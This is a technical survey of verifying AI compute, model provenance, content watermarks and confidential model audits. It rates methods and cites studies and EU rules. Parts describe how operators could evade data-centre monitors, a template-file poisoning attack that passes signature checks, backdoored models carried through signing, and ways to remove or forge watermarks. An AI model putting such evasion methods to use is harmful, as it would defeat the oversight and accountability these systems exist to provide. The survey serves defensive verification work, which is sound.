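Power use indicates how hard a data centre is working. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI agent used power, temperature, memory and similar readings to distinguish training from inference and estimate model size. The draft gives no error rate, and an operator could try to fool such a classifier by running dummy work. Power readings reveal few secrets, but they also can't identify a model or its data.

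Even if inspectors can account for a 100-megawatt site's power to within 1%, the operator could hide a 1-megawatt load. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, that is enough to run about 700 GPUs. At the speed assumed above, they would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, nearly enough to reach the EU threshold.

Network taps give much more detail. A glass splitter copies the light in a fibre-optic cable, and a simple device hashes the copied traffic. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the original data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes, and the operator feeds the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside the data centre, which rerun the work and report whether it complied with the rules. In principle, this can identify the model behind each answer and distinguish inference from training.

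Similar components are already in use elsewhere. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices to capture and timestamp traffic at its Frankfurt exchange. But nobody has measured how accurately the complete system would detect cheating. Monitoring inference requires taps only around groups of a few hundred chips, where the traffic is mostly text and files. During training, chips exchange far more data, so inspectors must either put the taps around the whole cluster or sample traffic on its fastest cables. Engineers at Amodo Design are still testing whether passive splitters work at those cables' speeds.

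An operator might also send data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. According to the draft, keeping such channels below a few kilobits per second is realistic. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a 2-terabyte model would take about 500 years, but a 500-character answer would take four seconds. The defence is therefore much stronger against theft of weights than against secret use of a model.

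Memory challenges test what a machine is storing. The inspector fills its memory with random data, then asks for unpredictable pieces of that data under a tight deadline. If the machine answers correctly and on time, its memory has no room for an undeclared model at that moment. An operator could cheat by keeping the data on another server, but fetching it would add one or two microseconds to a read that takes 70 to 200 nanoseconds locally. According to the draft, calculations put this delay at about ten times the timing noise on a well-tuned connection, but there is no known demonstration that a timing test can tell one server's memory from another's. The challenge reveals nothing about customers' data, but it interrupts normal work for tens of minutes, or for hours if the inspector also fills the solid-state drives.

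### Agreements between states

This kind of evidence is most needed when governments want to check each other. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules about computation in data centres but could do so after five years of serious effort. One route would combine simple verification devices in each data centre with a shared facility, inspected by both sides, where computers could analyse secret data without revealing it. Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons, because weapons are mobile and states are reluctant to open them to inspection.

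*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes that each government works with all its domestic companies and trusts no chip made by the other side. The sealed computers therefore come in at least three independent sets, one trusted by each government and one by a third party. A result leaves the room only if all the sets agree. A deliberate disagreement could still leak one bit of information, so the governments would have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

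The draft argues that such a system need not be perfect, because a government that cheats in secret has much to lose. Cheating doesn't pay if

*p* × *C* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* is the cost of being caught and *G* is the gain from cheating. If being caught costs ten times as much as cheating gains, any chance of detection above 10% is enough.

This argument holds only if inspectors can distinguish cheating from accidents. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run the size of Llama 3.1's would suffer between 100 and 1,000 silent hardware errors. The agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation. But as one reader objects in the comments on the draft, a cheater can pass off violations as errors if inspectors get used to dismissing mismatches. AI agents that judge whether a model's use was acceptable would also raise false alarms.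 The draft calls for tests of typical faults and an agreed procedure for investigating them, but it doesn't yet provide either.

Secret data centres are an even harder problem, and the draft leaves them out of scope. Taps and memory challenges don't work on a building inspectors don't know about. Satellite images and intelligence can reveal large investments in chips and power, but Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, governments would have to track chips from the factory onwards to get the complete list needed to support any claim about undeclared training.

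### Ratings

| Use | Adversary | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning segments of a training run | A developer that misreports its data or steps | Research | The original scheme can be forged, and the repairs lack tests at frontier scale |
| Proving that fine-tuning followed declared steps | A fine-tuning service that skips data or steps | Research | Prototypes cover LoRA on models of up to 13 billion parameters, at about 1,000 times the compute |
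| Proving the compute and procedure of frontier pre-training | The developer | Research | The best design is a blueprint that excludes mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning |
| Monitoring declared data centres with taps and memory challenges | A government that controls the site | Research | Some parts are in commercial use, but nobody has tested the whole system |
| Ruling out undeclared training runs | A government that may have secret sites | Research | Needs a complete inventory of chips, which no method here provides |

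## Tracking where models and data came from

Most methods for checking a training run are still only proposals. Ordinary record-keeping is further along, and it matters to many more people because most organisations that run an open model didn't train it. They download it, often in a version that someone else has modified, and need to know whether the files are the ones the developer released, how the developer made them and what data went into them. A record of this information is called provenance.

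### From training to server

A released model is a folder of files. Besides the weights, it contains settings, the table that turns text into tokens, and often a template, a short piece of code that arranges a conversation in the format the model expects. Signing the folder and checking it later takes five steps:

1. The developer's software hashes every file. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes.
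2. The training system proves its identity to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate for a signing key. With Sigstore, an open-source signing project, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, so nobody has to guard a long-term key.
3. The software signs the manifest.
4. It enters the signature and the certificate in a transparency log, a public Merkle tree to which people can add entries but from which nobody can remove one unnoticed.
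5. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature, the signer's identity and the log entry. It then hashes the files again and compares them with the manifest.

The log is a defence against insiders. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue employee who releases a model as if the company had signed it. The log makes that signature public, but the company still has to watch for entries it doesn't recognise.

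Step 5 takes little time. At 2 gigabytes a second, one processor needs about 17 minutes to hash a 2-terabyte model, and several processors can share the work. The user must also know whose signature to expect, because an attacker can put a valid signature on a malicious copy under another name.

Like any digital signature, this one proves who signed the files, but not that the model is safe or that the signer trained it. A developer whose training data contained a hidden back door will sign the back door along with the model, and a thief can sign a stolen model.

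The signature also protects only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses templates and other auxiliary files, and that passes the signature check if the developer signed only the weights. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack. This is rare on open model hubs, where people share models, because users treat templates as code they are free to edit.

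### Who signs and who checks

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the main signing tool in April 2025. The tool handles models of any format and size, and developers can sign with Sigstore or their own keys. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a matching specification two months later. OpenSSF credits contributors at Google, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and several other companies. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released in October, was still labelled "Alpha".

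NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC Catalog. OpenSSF also lists Google's Kaggle as a hub that has integrated the specification, although it describes automatic signing there as a prototype. OpenSSF's examples don't include Hugging Face, which hosts nearly three million models.

There appear to be no published figures on how many users check signatures before loading a model. The closest evidence is *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), which reports interviews with 17 experienced security practitioners. They found Sigstore easier than managing keys themselves, but integration problems, privacy concerns and organisational factors limited its use. Signing takes few resources and is technically mature compared with most of the tools covered so far, so the main thing missing is software that refuses unsigned models by default.

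### Build records and lists of ingredients

A signature on finished files leaves out how the developer made them. Software engineers record this with SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a scale for build records:

- At level 1, a record of the build exists.
- At level 2, a hosted build service generates the record and signs it.
- At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of their reach.

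For a model, such a record could identify the training program that produced the weights and the hashes of the datasets it ran on. This would help expose an intruder who swapped a dataset. It would do much less against a dishonest developer, because a frontier developer usually controls the build service, the signing key and the training cluster. Outsiders can often rebuild ordinary software to check its record, but they can't repeat a $100 million training run.

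An AI bill of materials lists items such as a model's datasets, parent models and licences. In the project discussion *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean treats the signature, the SLSA record and the bill of materials as separate statements that can share one signed format. A model can have any of them without the others.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100, and no model scored above 68.7.

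| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Training settings | 25% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risks | 10% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |

Almost every model had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions went beyond placeholder text. The tool found no statement of intended use for any model. It probably missed some, since many documentation pages on Hugging Face have a section on intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect the results.

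A complete list can still be false. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats, document lineage without verifying it cryptographically, as Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Erfan and colleagues describe research systems that go further, including AIBoMGen, which generates and signs the list during training, and Atlas, which adds trusted execution environments and transparency logs.

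### What went into the data

A good dataset record lists each document's source, collection date, licence and hash, and every later change. Filtering and deduplication need their own records. If a developer removes pages that score below 0.6 on a quality classifier, nobody can repeat the selection without the exact classifier and threshold. Deduplication keeps one of several identical pages, and the copy it keeps may come from a site that reposted the text under the wrong licence.

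Licence records are unreliable even for carefully assembled datasets. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. It reported that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%.

Errors in a model or dataset can also affect the models built from it. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestry of 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps away from the final model. The developers of OLMo 3, an unusually open model, avoided direct use of Meta's Llama models because of their licence. However, OLMo 3's training data include prompts from the OpenThoughts3 dataset, some of which came from another dataset, Big-Math, where Llama 3.1 had rewritten them. Hong and colleagues call this a potential licence violation.

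Missing records can also affect a model's behaviour. Anthropic accidentally trained an early version of Claude 4 on web text that contained Claude 3's hallucinations, and the new model repeated them.

OLMo 3's map has 681 nodes (datasets, models, websites and so on), while Claude 4's has 56. The difference mostly reflects how much the developers disclose. Every map except the one for Alpaca, a small model from 2023, includes unnamed sources. Even for OLMo 3, documentation for six sources has disappeared or could not be found. The maps may also miss some disclosures, because Hong and colleagues used only one document for each item.

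Developers can't fill such gaps afterwards for text collected from the whole web. Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion training tokens would fill about 15.6 billion pages of 1,000 tokens each. At one minute per page, one person would need about 130,000 working years to review them. Software can speed up parts of the review, but it can't recover facts that nobody recorded. Many pages state no licence, some contain text from several owners, and others have changed or vanished since the crawl. The only practical time to record a page's source is when the crawler collects it.

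Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, though not item-by-item records. Developers of older models have until August 2027. The official template covers the main public datasets, licensed data, user data, synthetic data and web crawling. For crawled text, large developers list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. A newspaper can use this list to find out that a developer crawled its site, but not which articles the developer used. A small site may not appear. Developers write the summaries themselves, with no cryptographic link to the data.

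### Comparing weights when records are missing

Hugging Face lets publishers name a model's parent but doesn't verify the claim. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that over 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. These gaps also make it harder to track data, because a model inherits its ancestors' training data, as *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) points out.

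If two models' weights are public, anyone can compare them. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so they remain very similar to the parent's. Bin Adil and Aamir measure this similarity with the cosine between samples of the weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

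*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) turns such comparisons into exact probabilities. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so if two developers started from different random weights, neuron 7 in one model should resemble neuron 7 in the other no more than it resembles any other neuron in that layer. A tester can therefore shuffle one model's neurons many times and measure the similarity after each shuffle. If the models are independent, the original order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching better than all of 999 shuffles. Tests of this kind correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs of open models, even after long fine-tuning.

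But a thief can shuffle the neurons too without changing the model's answers. A second test in the same work counters this by matching neurons according to how they respond, though unlike the first, it doesn't give exact probabilities.

The need for reliable error rates became clear in July 2025, when an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. One statistic computed from the two models' weights correlated at 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim, and no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis.

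Bin Adil and Aamir built their tool for such disputes. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of the full 15 gigabytes. In a test on 15 models, it identified all 13 parents and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with non-parent models. With so few comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.8%. At that rate, checking one model against all 37 in the tool's database would produce about one false match on average. The results are promising, but too limited to support a public accusation on their own.

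### Comparing answers

Testers of a closed model can see only its outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena send random prompts to the suspect model, its alleged parent and a group of unrelated models, then compare the first token of each answer (*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, 2025). Suppose the suspect's first token matches the alleged parent's on 600 of 1,000 prompts and the closest unrelated model's on 400. That gap is about nine times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

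On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90 to 95% of the matches the test reported were correct, and it found 80 to 90% of the true matches. Up to one in ten reported matches was therefore false, and that share would be higher in a collection where fewer models had a parent on the list. Two medical models trained on similar data may also agree often, even if neither was derived from the other. Heavy fine-tuning weakens the signal, and Nikolić and colleagues assume that the suspect model's developer isn't trying to evade the test.

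An owner can prepare for disputes by training a fingerprint into the model before release, usually a set of secret prompts with unusual answers. Many such fingerprints are fragile. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning completely erased one called Chain&Hash. Merging, which averages the weights of two models, can also damage fingerprints. With *FPEdit* (2025), the secret prompts still worked 99 to 100% of the time when the fingerprinted model made up at least 80% of the mixture, but only 58% of the time at 70%. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads the fingerprint over many answers and adds an error-correcting code, and the fingerprint stayed readable in every merge tested. Since these results come from the methods' own developers, they are weak evidence of how well a fingerprint would survive a determined thief's attempts to remove it.

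### Distillation

Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Comparing the two models' weights can't detect this, because the student's weights don't come from the teacher.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measure how much better the suspect model predicts text written by each possible teacher than an earlier version of the suspect does. For example, if average error per token falls by 0.30 on teacher A's text and by 0.10 on teacher B's, the 0.20 gap suggests that A was the teacher. The test reports distillation if the gap is above a threshold.

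The threshold is hard to set. When Rawat and colleagues calibrated it on other students of the same teacher, the test was right in 82.9% of cases. For a teacher not used in calibration, accuracy fell to 60.5%. When the real teacher wasn't on the list of candidates, the test named a wrong one for 5 of 19 students. It did better on seven real models trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, detecting six with no false positives. But when the testers had only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, they couldn't identify it as the teacher of any model. This is a serious limitation because many closed models hide their full reasoning. The method also needs the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to each token, which many services don't reveal.

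*Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, found that single examples hardly distinguish students (models trained on a teacher model's output) from independent models, while combining many examples separated 50 models of each type perfectly. However, the auditor has to train the comparison models, and with 50 of them the p-value can't fall below 1/51, or about 2%. If the suspect's developer paraphrased the teacher's text before training on it, the auditor needs new comparison models trained on paraphrases.

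The owner of a teacher model can also hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in the model's answers and look for traces of it in suspected student models. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), the rate of false accusations matched the chosen threshold, which makes the result easier to defend in a dispute. Rawat and colleagues warn that later training can often weaken or remove these watermarks.

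### Ratings

| Use | Adversary | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| File integrity: confirming that a downloaded model is the one its publisher signed | Someone who alters the files after signing | Production-ready | NVIDIA signs every model version it hosts in its catalogue, and users can check the signatures; most other hubs lag behind |
| Build history: showing how a developer trained a model | An intruder in the training system | Research | Signed build records are in use for ordinary software, but for model training they are mostly prototypes |
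| Dataset history: tracing a model's data to their sources and licences | Careless record-keeping | Partial | Records exist at full scale but have large gaps, and outsiders can't detect a deliberate omission |
| Inferred lineage: finding the parent of an open model from its weights | A publisher who hides the parent but doesn't disguise the weights | Partial | Works on real models, but the tests are too small to establish low error rates |
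| Inferred lineage: detecting distillation from a model's outputs | A developer who denies using a rival's answers | Research | Accuracy drops for unfamiliar teachers and when the teacher's reasoning is hidden |

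## Marking and tracing AI-generated content

Someone who receives a single picture or paragraph usually can't examine the model behind it and only wants to know whether AI made it. The two main ways to make this possible are signed metadata, which attach a record of the content's origin to the file, and watermarks, which slightly change the content itself so that a detector can recognise it later. Watermarks are harder to remove than metadata, which are easily lost, but they often show only that a certain company's system produced or edited the content, while metadata can hold a detailed history.

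### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Its records are called Content Credentials. A camera, an image generator or an editing program makes one in four steps:

1. It writes a manifest, which lists facts such as the tool, the time and whether a generative model produced the picture.
2. It hashes the picture and adds the hash to the manifest.
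3. It signs the manifest with a private key. A certificate names the key's owner, and a time-stamping service can confirm the date.
4. It stores the manifest in the file. If an editing program later changes the picture, it adds a new manifest and keeps the old one as part of the history.

A program checks the file much as it would check a signed model. It hashes the file again, compares the result with the hash in the manifest, and verifies the signature and its certificate.

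A picture with a valid credential can still be misleading, since a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake. Signing devices can also have faults. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates after a photographer showed that one model would sign an image it hadn't captured.

Anyone can remove a manifest by taking a screenshot, which creates a new file without one. Many websites also drop the manifest with other metadata when they resize pictures. Some systems therefore add a watermark containing an identifier that a checker can use to look up a stored copy of the manifest.

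### Watermarks

Many image watermarks rely on two neural networks trained together. One changes the pixels by amounts too small to see, and the other learns to recognise those changes even after someone crops or compresses the picture. Audio watermarking changes the sound wave in a similar way. The detector computes a score, and its operator chooses how high the score must be before the file counts as marked.

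A text watermark has to affect the choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues introduced the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before each new token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half. It slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, and the model then picks a token as usual. Anyone with the key can recreate every split and count the green tokens without the model.

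In unmarked text, half of all tokens count as green by chance. For a text of *T* tokens, of which *G* are green, the detector computes

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4),

which is the number of standard deviations by which *G* exceeds its expected value. If 130 of 200 tokens are green,

*z* = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.24.

The normal approximation gives a false-alarm chance of about 1 in 90,000 at this level. The exact calculation, which treats each token as a coin flip, gives about 1 in 75,000, so a university that tested a million human-written essays of this length would wrongly flag about 13. Both calculations assume that the tokens' colours are independent. A text that repeats a phrase also repeats its colours, so the detector should count each repeated pair of tokens only once.

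Short texts give much weaker evidence. If a text has only 50 tokens and 65% of them are again green, *z* is 2.12, and about 1 in 60 unmarked texts would score at least that high.

Watermarks are harder to detect in predictable text, where one token is often far more likely than the others. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, a watermark that multiplies the green token's odds by 7.4 raises its probability from 50% to 88%. But a model completing "The capital of France is" might give "Paris" a probability of 99%. If "Paris" is red and the only alternative is green, the same boost raises the alternative's probability from 1% to just 7%. If "Paris" is green, the model would almost always have picked it without the boost. Averaged over both cases, the chosen token is green about 53% of the time. A detector would need about 3,900 such tokens to reach a *z* of 4.24, compared with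 31 tokens chosen from equally likely pairs.

Google's text watermark, part of its SynthID family of watermarks, also adjusts token probabilities. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind open-sources AI text watermarking for Gemini* reports that the method can mark as few as three sentences but is more reliable on longer texts.

### How widely companies use them

In May 2025, Google reported that about 10 billion items had been marked with SynthID. A year later, it reported over 100 billion images and videos. By October 2026 the total had passed 180 billion images and videos, plus 240,000 years of audio, according to International Business Times' *Google Launches SynthID Detector Worldwide*. These are Google's own figures for content that it and its partners have marked, and they don't show how much of that content a detector could still recognise after people shared it.

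OpenAI, ElevenLabs and the South Korean company Kakao agreed in May 2026 to adopt SynthID, which Nvidia was already working on with Google. In October Google opened its detection website to the public. The site checks images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple's images to follow, and handles about a million requests a day. A picture that tests negative may still be AI-generated, because Meta and Microsoft, among others, don't use SynthID. The detector also can't distinguish a generated scene from a real photograph that someone edited with AI, so a positive result doesn't show that AI made the whole picture.

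Text watermarks are newer in most products. Google has used SynthID for text in its Gemini app since 2024 and has published the code. Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU* reports that Anthropic released a watermark for Claude's text in August 2026, and that OpenAI is introducing one called textGrain for ChatGPT users in the EU. OpenAI's API customers outside the EU can turn it on for some models.

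C2PA support now extends from cameras to platforms. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Eleven Labs, And More To Adopt Google’s SynthID Watermarking Technology* (2026), Google describes its Pixel 10 as the first smartphone with Content Credentials built into the camera app. Google has also announced Content Credentials for video on three generations of Pixel phones. Its Gemini app can check the credentials, and Meta has confirmed that Instagram will label photographs that carry them. Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro adds C2PA metadata to its pictures.

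Marking has been weakest at the point where content is uploaded to platforms. In October 2025 The Washington Post posted an AI-generated video with Content Credentials on eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, in a note in the description. Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-generated items on several large platforms that year and found correct labels on only about 30%. Both tests counted visible labels, so they may understate how often the metadata survived. They also predate the EU's marking duty, and platforms may have improved since.

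### Removing and forging marks

Developers test their watermarks against ordinary changes to a file. *SynthID-Image*, a 2025 paper on Google's image watermark, tests it on 10,000 images under 30 common transformations. Such tests help predict what happens when people share images normally, but they don't cover an attacker who adapts to the watermark.

Outside researchers have often succeeded in removing image watermarks. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes an attack that requires neither access to the detector nor knowledge of how the watermark works. After the attack, the most robust watermark tested was detected in only 43% of images. IEEE Spectrum reported that the attack also removed about 79% of SynthID watermarks, a figure Google disputed. In a removal contest at NeurIPS 2024, the winning team removed 95.7% of the watermarks with little visible damage to the images (Shamshad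 et al., 2025). The contest used research watermarks, so its result doesn't directly apply to commercial ones.

Light editing can make a text watermark much harder to detect. OpenAI found that replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut textGrain's detection accuracy from about 92% to 66%. textGrain may work differently in detail, but the green-token example helps explain the drop. Each replaced token also changes the split for the token after it, so replacing 10% of the tokens leaves only about 81% of the pairs intact. The expected surplus of green tokens falls from 30 to about 24, and *z* drops from 4.24 to 3.44. A detector with a threshold of 4 would miss the text. Business Today reports that textGrain also struggles with very short passages, mathematical answers and translations.

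Forgery may be worse than removal, because a false mark could discredit a genuine photograph or get an honest student accused of cheating. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, spent less than $50 on queries to learn enough about several text watermarks to imitate them, with an average success rate above 80%. Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single marked image can be enough to forge some image watermarks. C2PA signatures are much harder to forge because the attacker needs a trusted private key or a flaw in a signing device. It makes sense to use both methods together, since a watermark can survive the loss of metadata and a signature gives stronger evidence of who made the file.

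### Limits in theory

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that under certain assumptions no watermark can withstand every attacker. The attacker must be able to judge whether an altered version is still good, and to make random changes that often preserve its quality. The attacker keeps the changes that do, and after enough of them the result hardly depends on the marked original. The attacker doesn't need the watermark's key, and can use a weaker model than the one that produced the content.

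Despite the proof, watermarks can still label most AI content in circulation, because most people who forward a picture won't run hundreds of alterations on it. But watermarks are a poor defence against a well-funded disinformation campaign.

A second result concerns text detectors of any kind. Let *d* be the total variation distance between AI text and human text, which is 0 if their statistics are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, show that the chance of a detector ranking a random AI text above a random human one is at most

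1/2 + *d* − *d*²/2.

With *d* = 0.2, this is 68%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A watermark increases *d* for anyone who has the key, but a good paraphrase can lower it again.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the evidence grows with the amount of text. With *d* = 0.2, a detector that combined 200 independent passages could in principle keep both its false alarm rate and its miss rate below 2%, though passages from a single writer are rarely independent. Combining passages could help a platform investigate an account with hundreds of posts, but it won't help a teacher with one essay.

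### Open models and private detectors

A company can watermark everything its own servers produce. But once it publishes a model's weights, users can run the model with software that leaves the watermark out. Training the watermark into the weights makes it harder to remove, but later fine-tuning can weaken it. Signed metadata has a similar problem, because a signing key stored on the user's computer is hard to keep secret, and a user who extracts it can sign anything.

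If the developer publishes a detector's secret key, anyone can check text for the watermark, but an attacker can also use the key to forge the watermark or confirm its removal. Even if the key stays hidden behind a public website, an attacker can test altered versions of a text until one goes undetected. Restricting access reduces that risk. OpenAI initially offers its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, though it says this is partly because the watermark is unreliable on edited and very short text. But restricting access also means fewer people can check the detector's error rates, so a newspaper or court has to trust the company's word.

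*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) proposes hiding a digital signature in the text. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, but only the holder of the private key can create it. This protects against forgery, but someone can still remove the signature by rewriting the text.

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Article 50(4) separately requires organisations that publish deepfakes, or certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest, to tell people that the content was generated or manipulated by AI.

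These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July, gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty (Council of the European Union, 2026). That deadline has passed, so the marking duty now covers both old and new systems. The law firm Faegre Drinker puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

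Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, set out how companies can meet these requirements. The code is voluntary, but signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Its main technical measures are:

- **Two layers for most media.** Images, audio, video and text in formats that can hold metadata need both signed metadata and an invisible watermark.
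- **One layer for plain text.** Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only above 200 tokens.
- **Free detectors.** Providers can offer a public specification, software or an online service. They may restrict text-watermark detectors to verified experts until the technology improves.
- **Robustness tests.** These cover compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing and repeated translation, as well as deliberate removal and copying of marks.

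The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC, a standards body for the news media, considers it the only technology that meets the criteria for signed metadata. IPTC also points out that fact-checkers have to try each provider's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal in the content that identifies the right detector.

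The code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata, although labels have often disappeared during upload. It also sets no numerical pass marks. Until the EU recognises common benchmarks, providers test against their own, so outsiders can't easily compare them. A company can ask for a signed copy of a detector's result, with the time and a hash of the content. This proves what the detector returned, but not that the result was correct.

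The European Commission listed 266 signatories on 18 November 2026, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among them. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney were not on the list. Both can use other methods, but they would have to show regulators that those methods are adequate.

According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission's final guidelines keep open-source systems under Article 50 but distinguish them from components, such as a model that isn't itself a complete system. Someone who publishes only weights may therefore fall outside the duty, while a company that builds an image generator on those weights falls within it. The code encourages model developers to build in watermarks for such companies to use, but a private user can still run the model without one.

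### Ratings

| Use | Adversary | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting changes to a file that still has its Content Credentials | Someone who alters the file after signing | Production-ready | In service in phones and image generators, and anyone can check the signature |
| Recognising marked images, video and audio after normal sharing | Someone who crops or compresses files without trying to remove the mark | Partial | SynthID works at very large scale, but outsiders have to trust Google's detector |
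| Recognising watermarked text | A user who makes light edits | Partial | Large providers have introduced it, but small changes weaken it and access to detectors is limited |
| Identifying AI content whose maker wants to hide its origin | Someone who removes the marks or runs an open model without them | Research | Published attacks defeat many watermarks, and no method forces users of open models to add one |

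## Testing a model without exposing its weights or the tests

When outsiders test how dangerous a model is, the developer doesn't want to hand over weights that a rival or a criminal could copy. The evaluator doesn't want to hand over the questions, because a developer who has seen them can train the model to pass. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, adds that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. The public has to decide whether to believe the score without seeing the weights or the questions.

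Normally, either the developer exposes the model's weights or the evaluator exposes its tests. Most often, the evaluator sends its questions through the developer's API and the developer promises not to keep them, but the evaluator can't check that promise. Readers of the score also have to trust that the API served the model the developer sells.

### An audit inside an enclave

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can serve as neutral ground. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe an audit that works like this:

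1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the audit code and the test questions.
2. An enclave starts from a public software image, creates a temporary pair of keys and issues an attestation that includes the public key.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can read them, and the auditor does the same with the code and questions.
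4. The enclave decrypts everything, hashes it and runs the audit code on the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off area that keeps either side's code from tampering with the hashes.
5. The audit code outputs one overall score. The enclave signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes it in a public log.

The developer can later load the model into another enclave to serve customers. That enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer then comes with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. Abraham and Bucknall couldn't find such a link at any of the nine companies they examined.

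Publishing only one score also limits how much a dishonest auditor could leak about the weights. A count of correct answers to 500 questions has 501 possible values, so it can carry at most about nine bits of information, while the text of those answers could carry far more.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had no GPU, so the model ran on CPUs with its weights reduced to 4 bits each. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering exam questions, summaries and toxic conversations.

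| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price of 100,000 tokens | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, one GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues give the overhead as 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, but that figure matches the cost of running on CPUs without an enclave. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the difference comes from using CPUs instead of a GPU, since adding the enclave roughly doubled the price.

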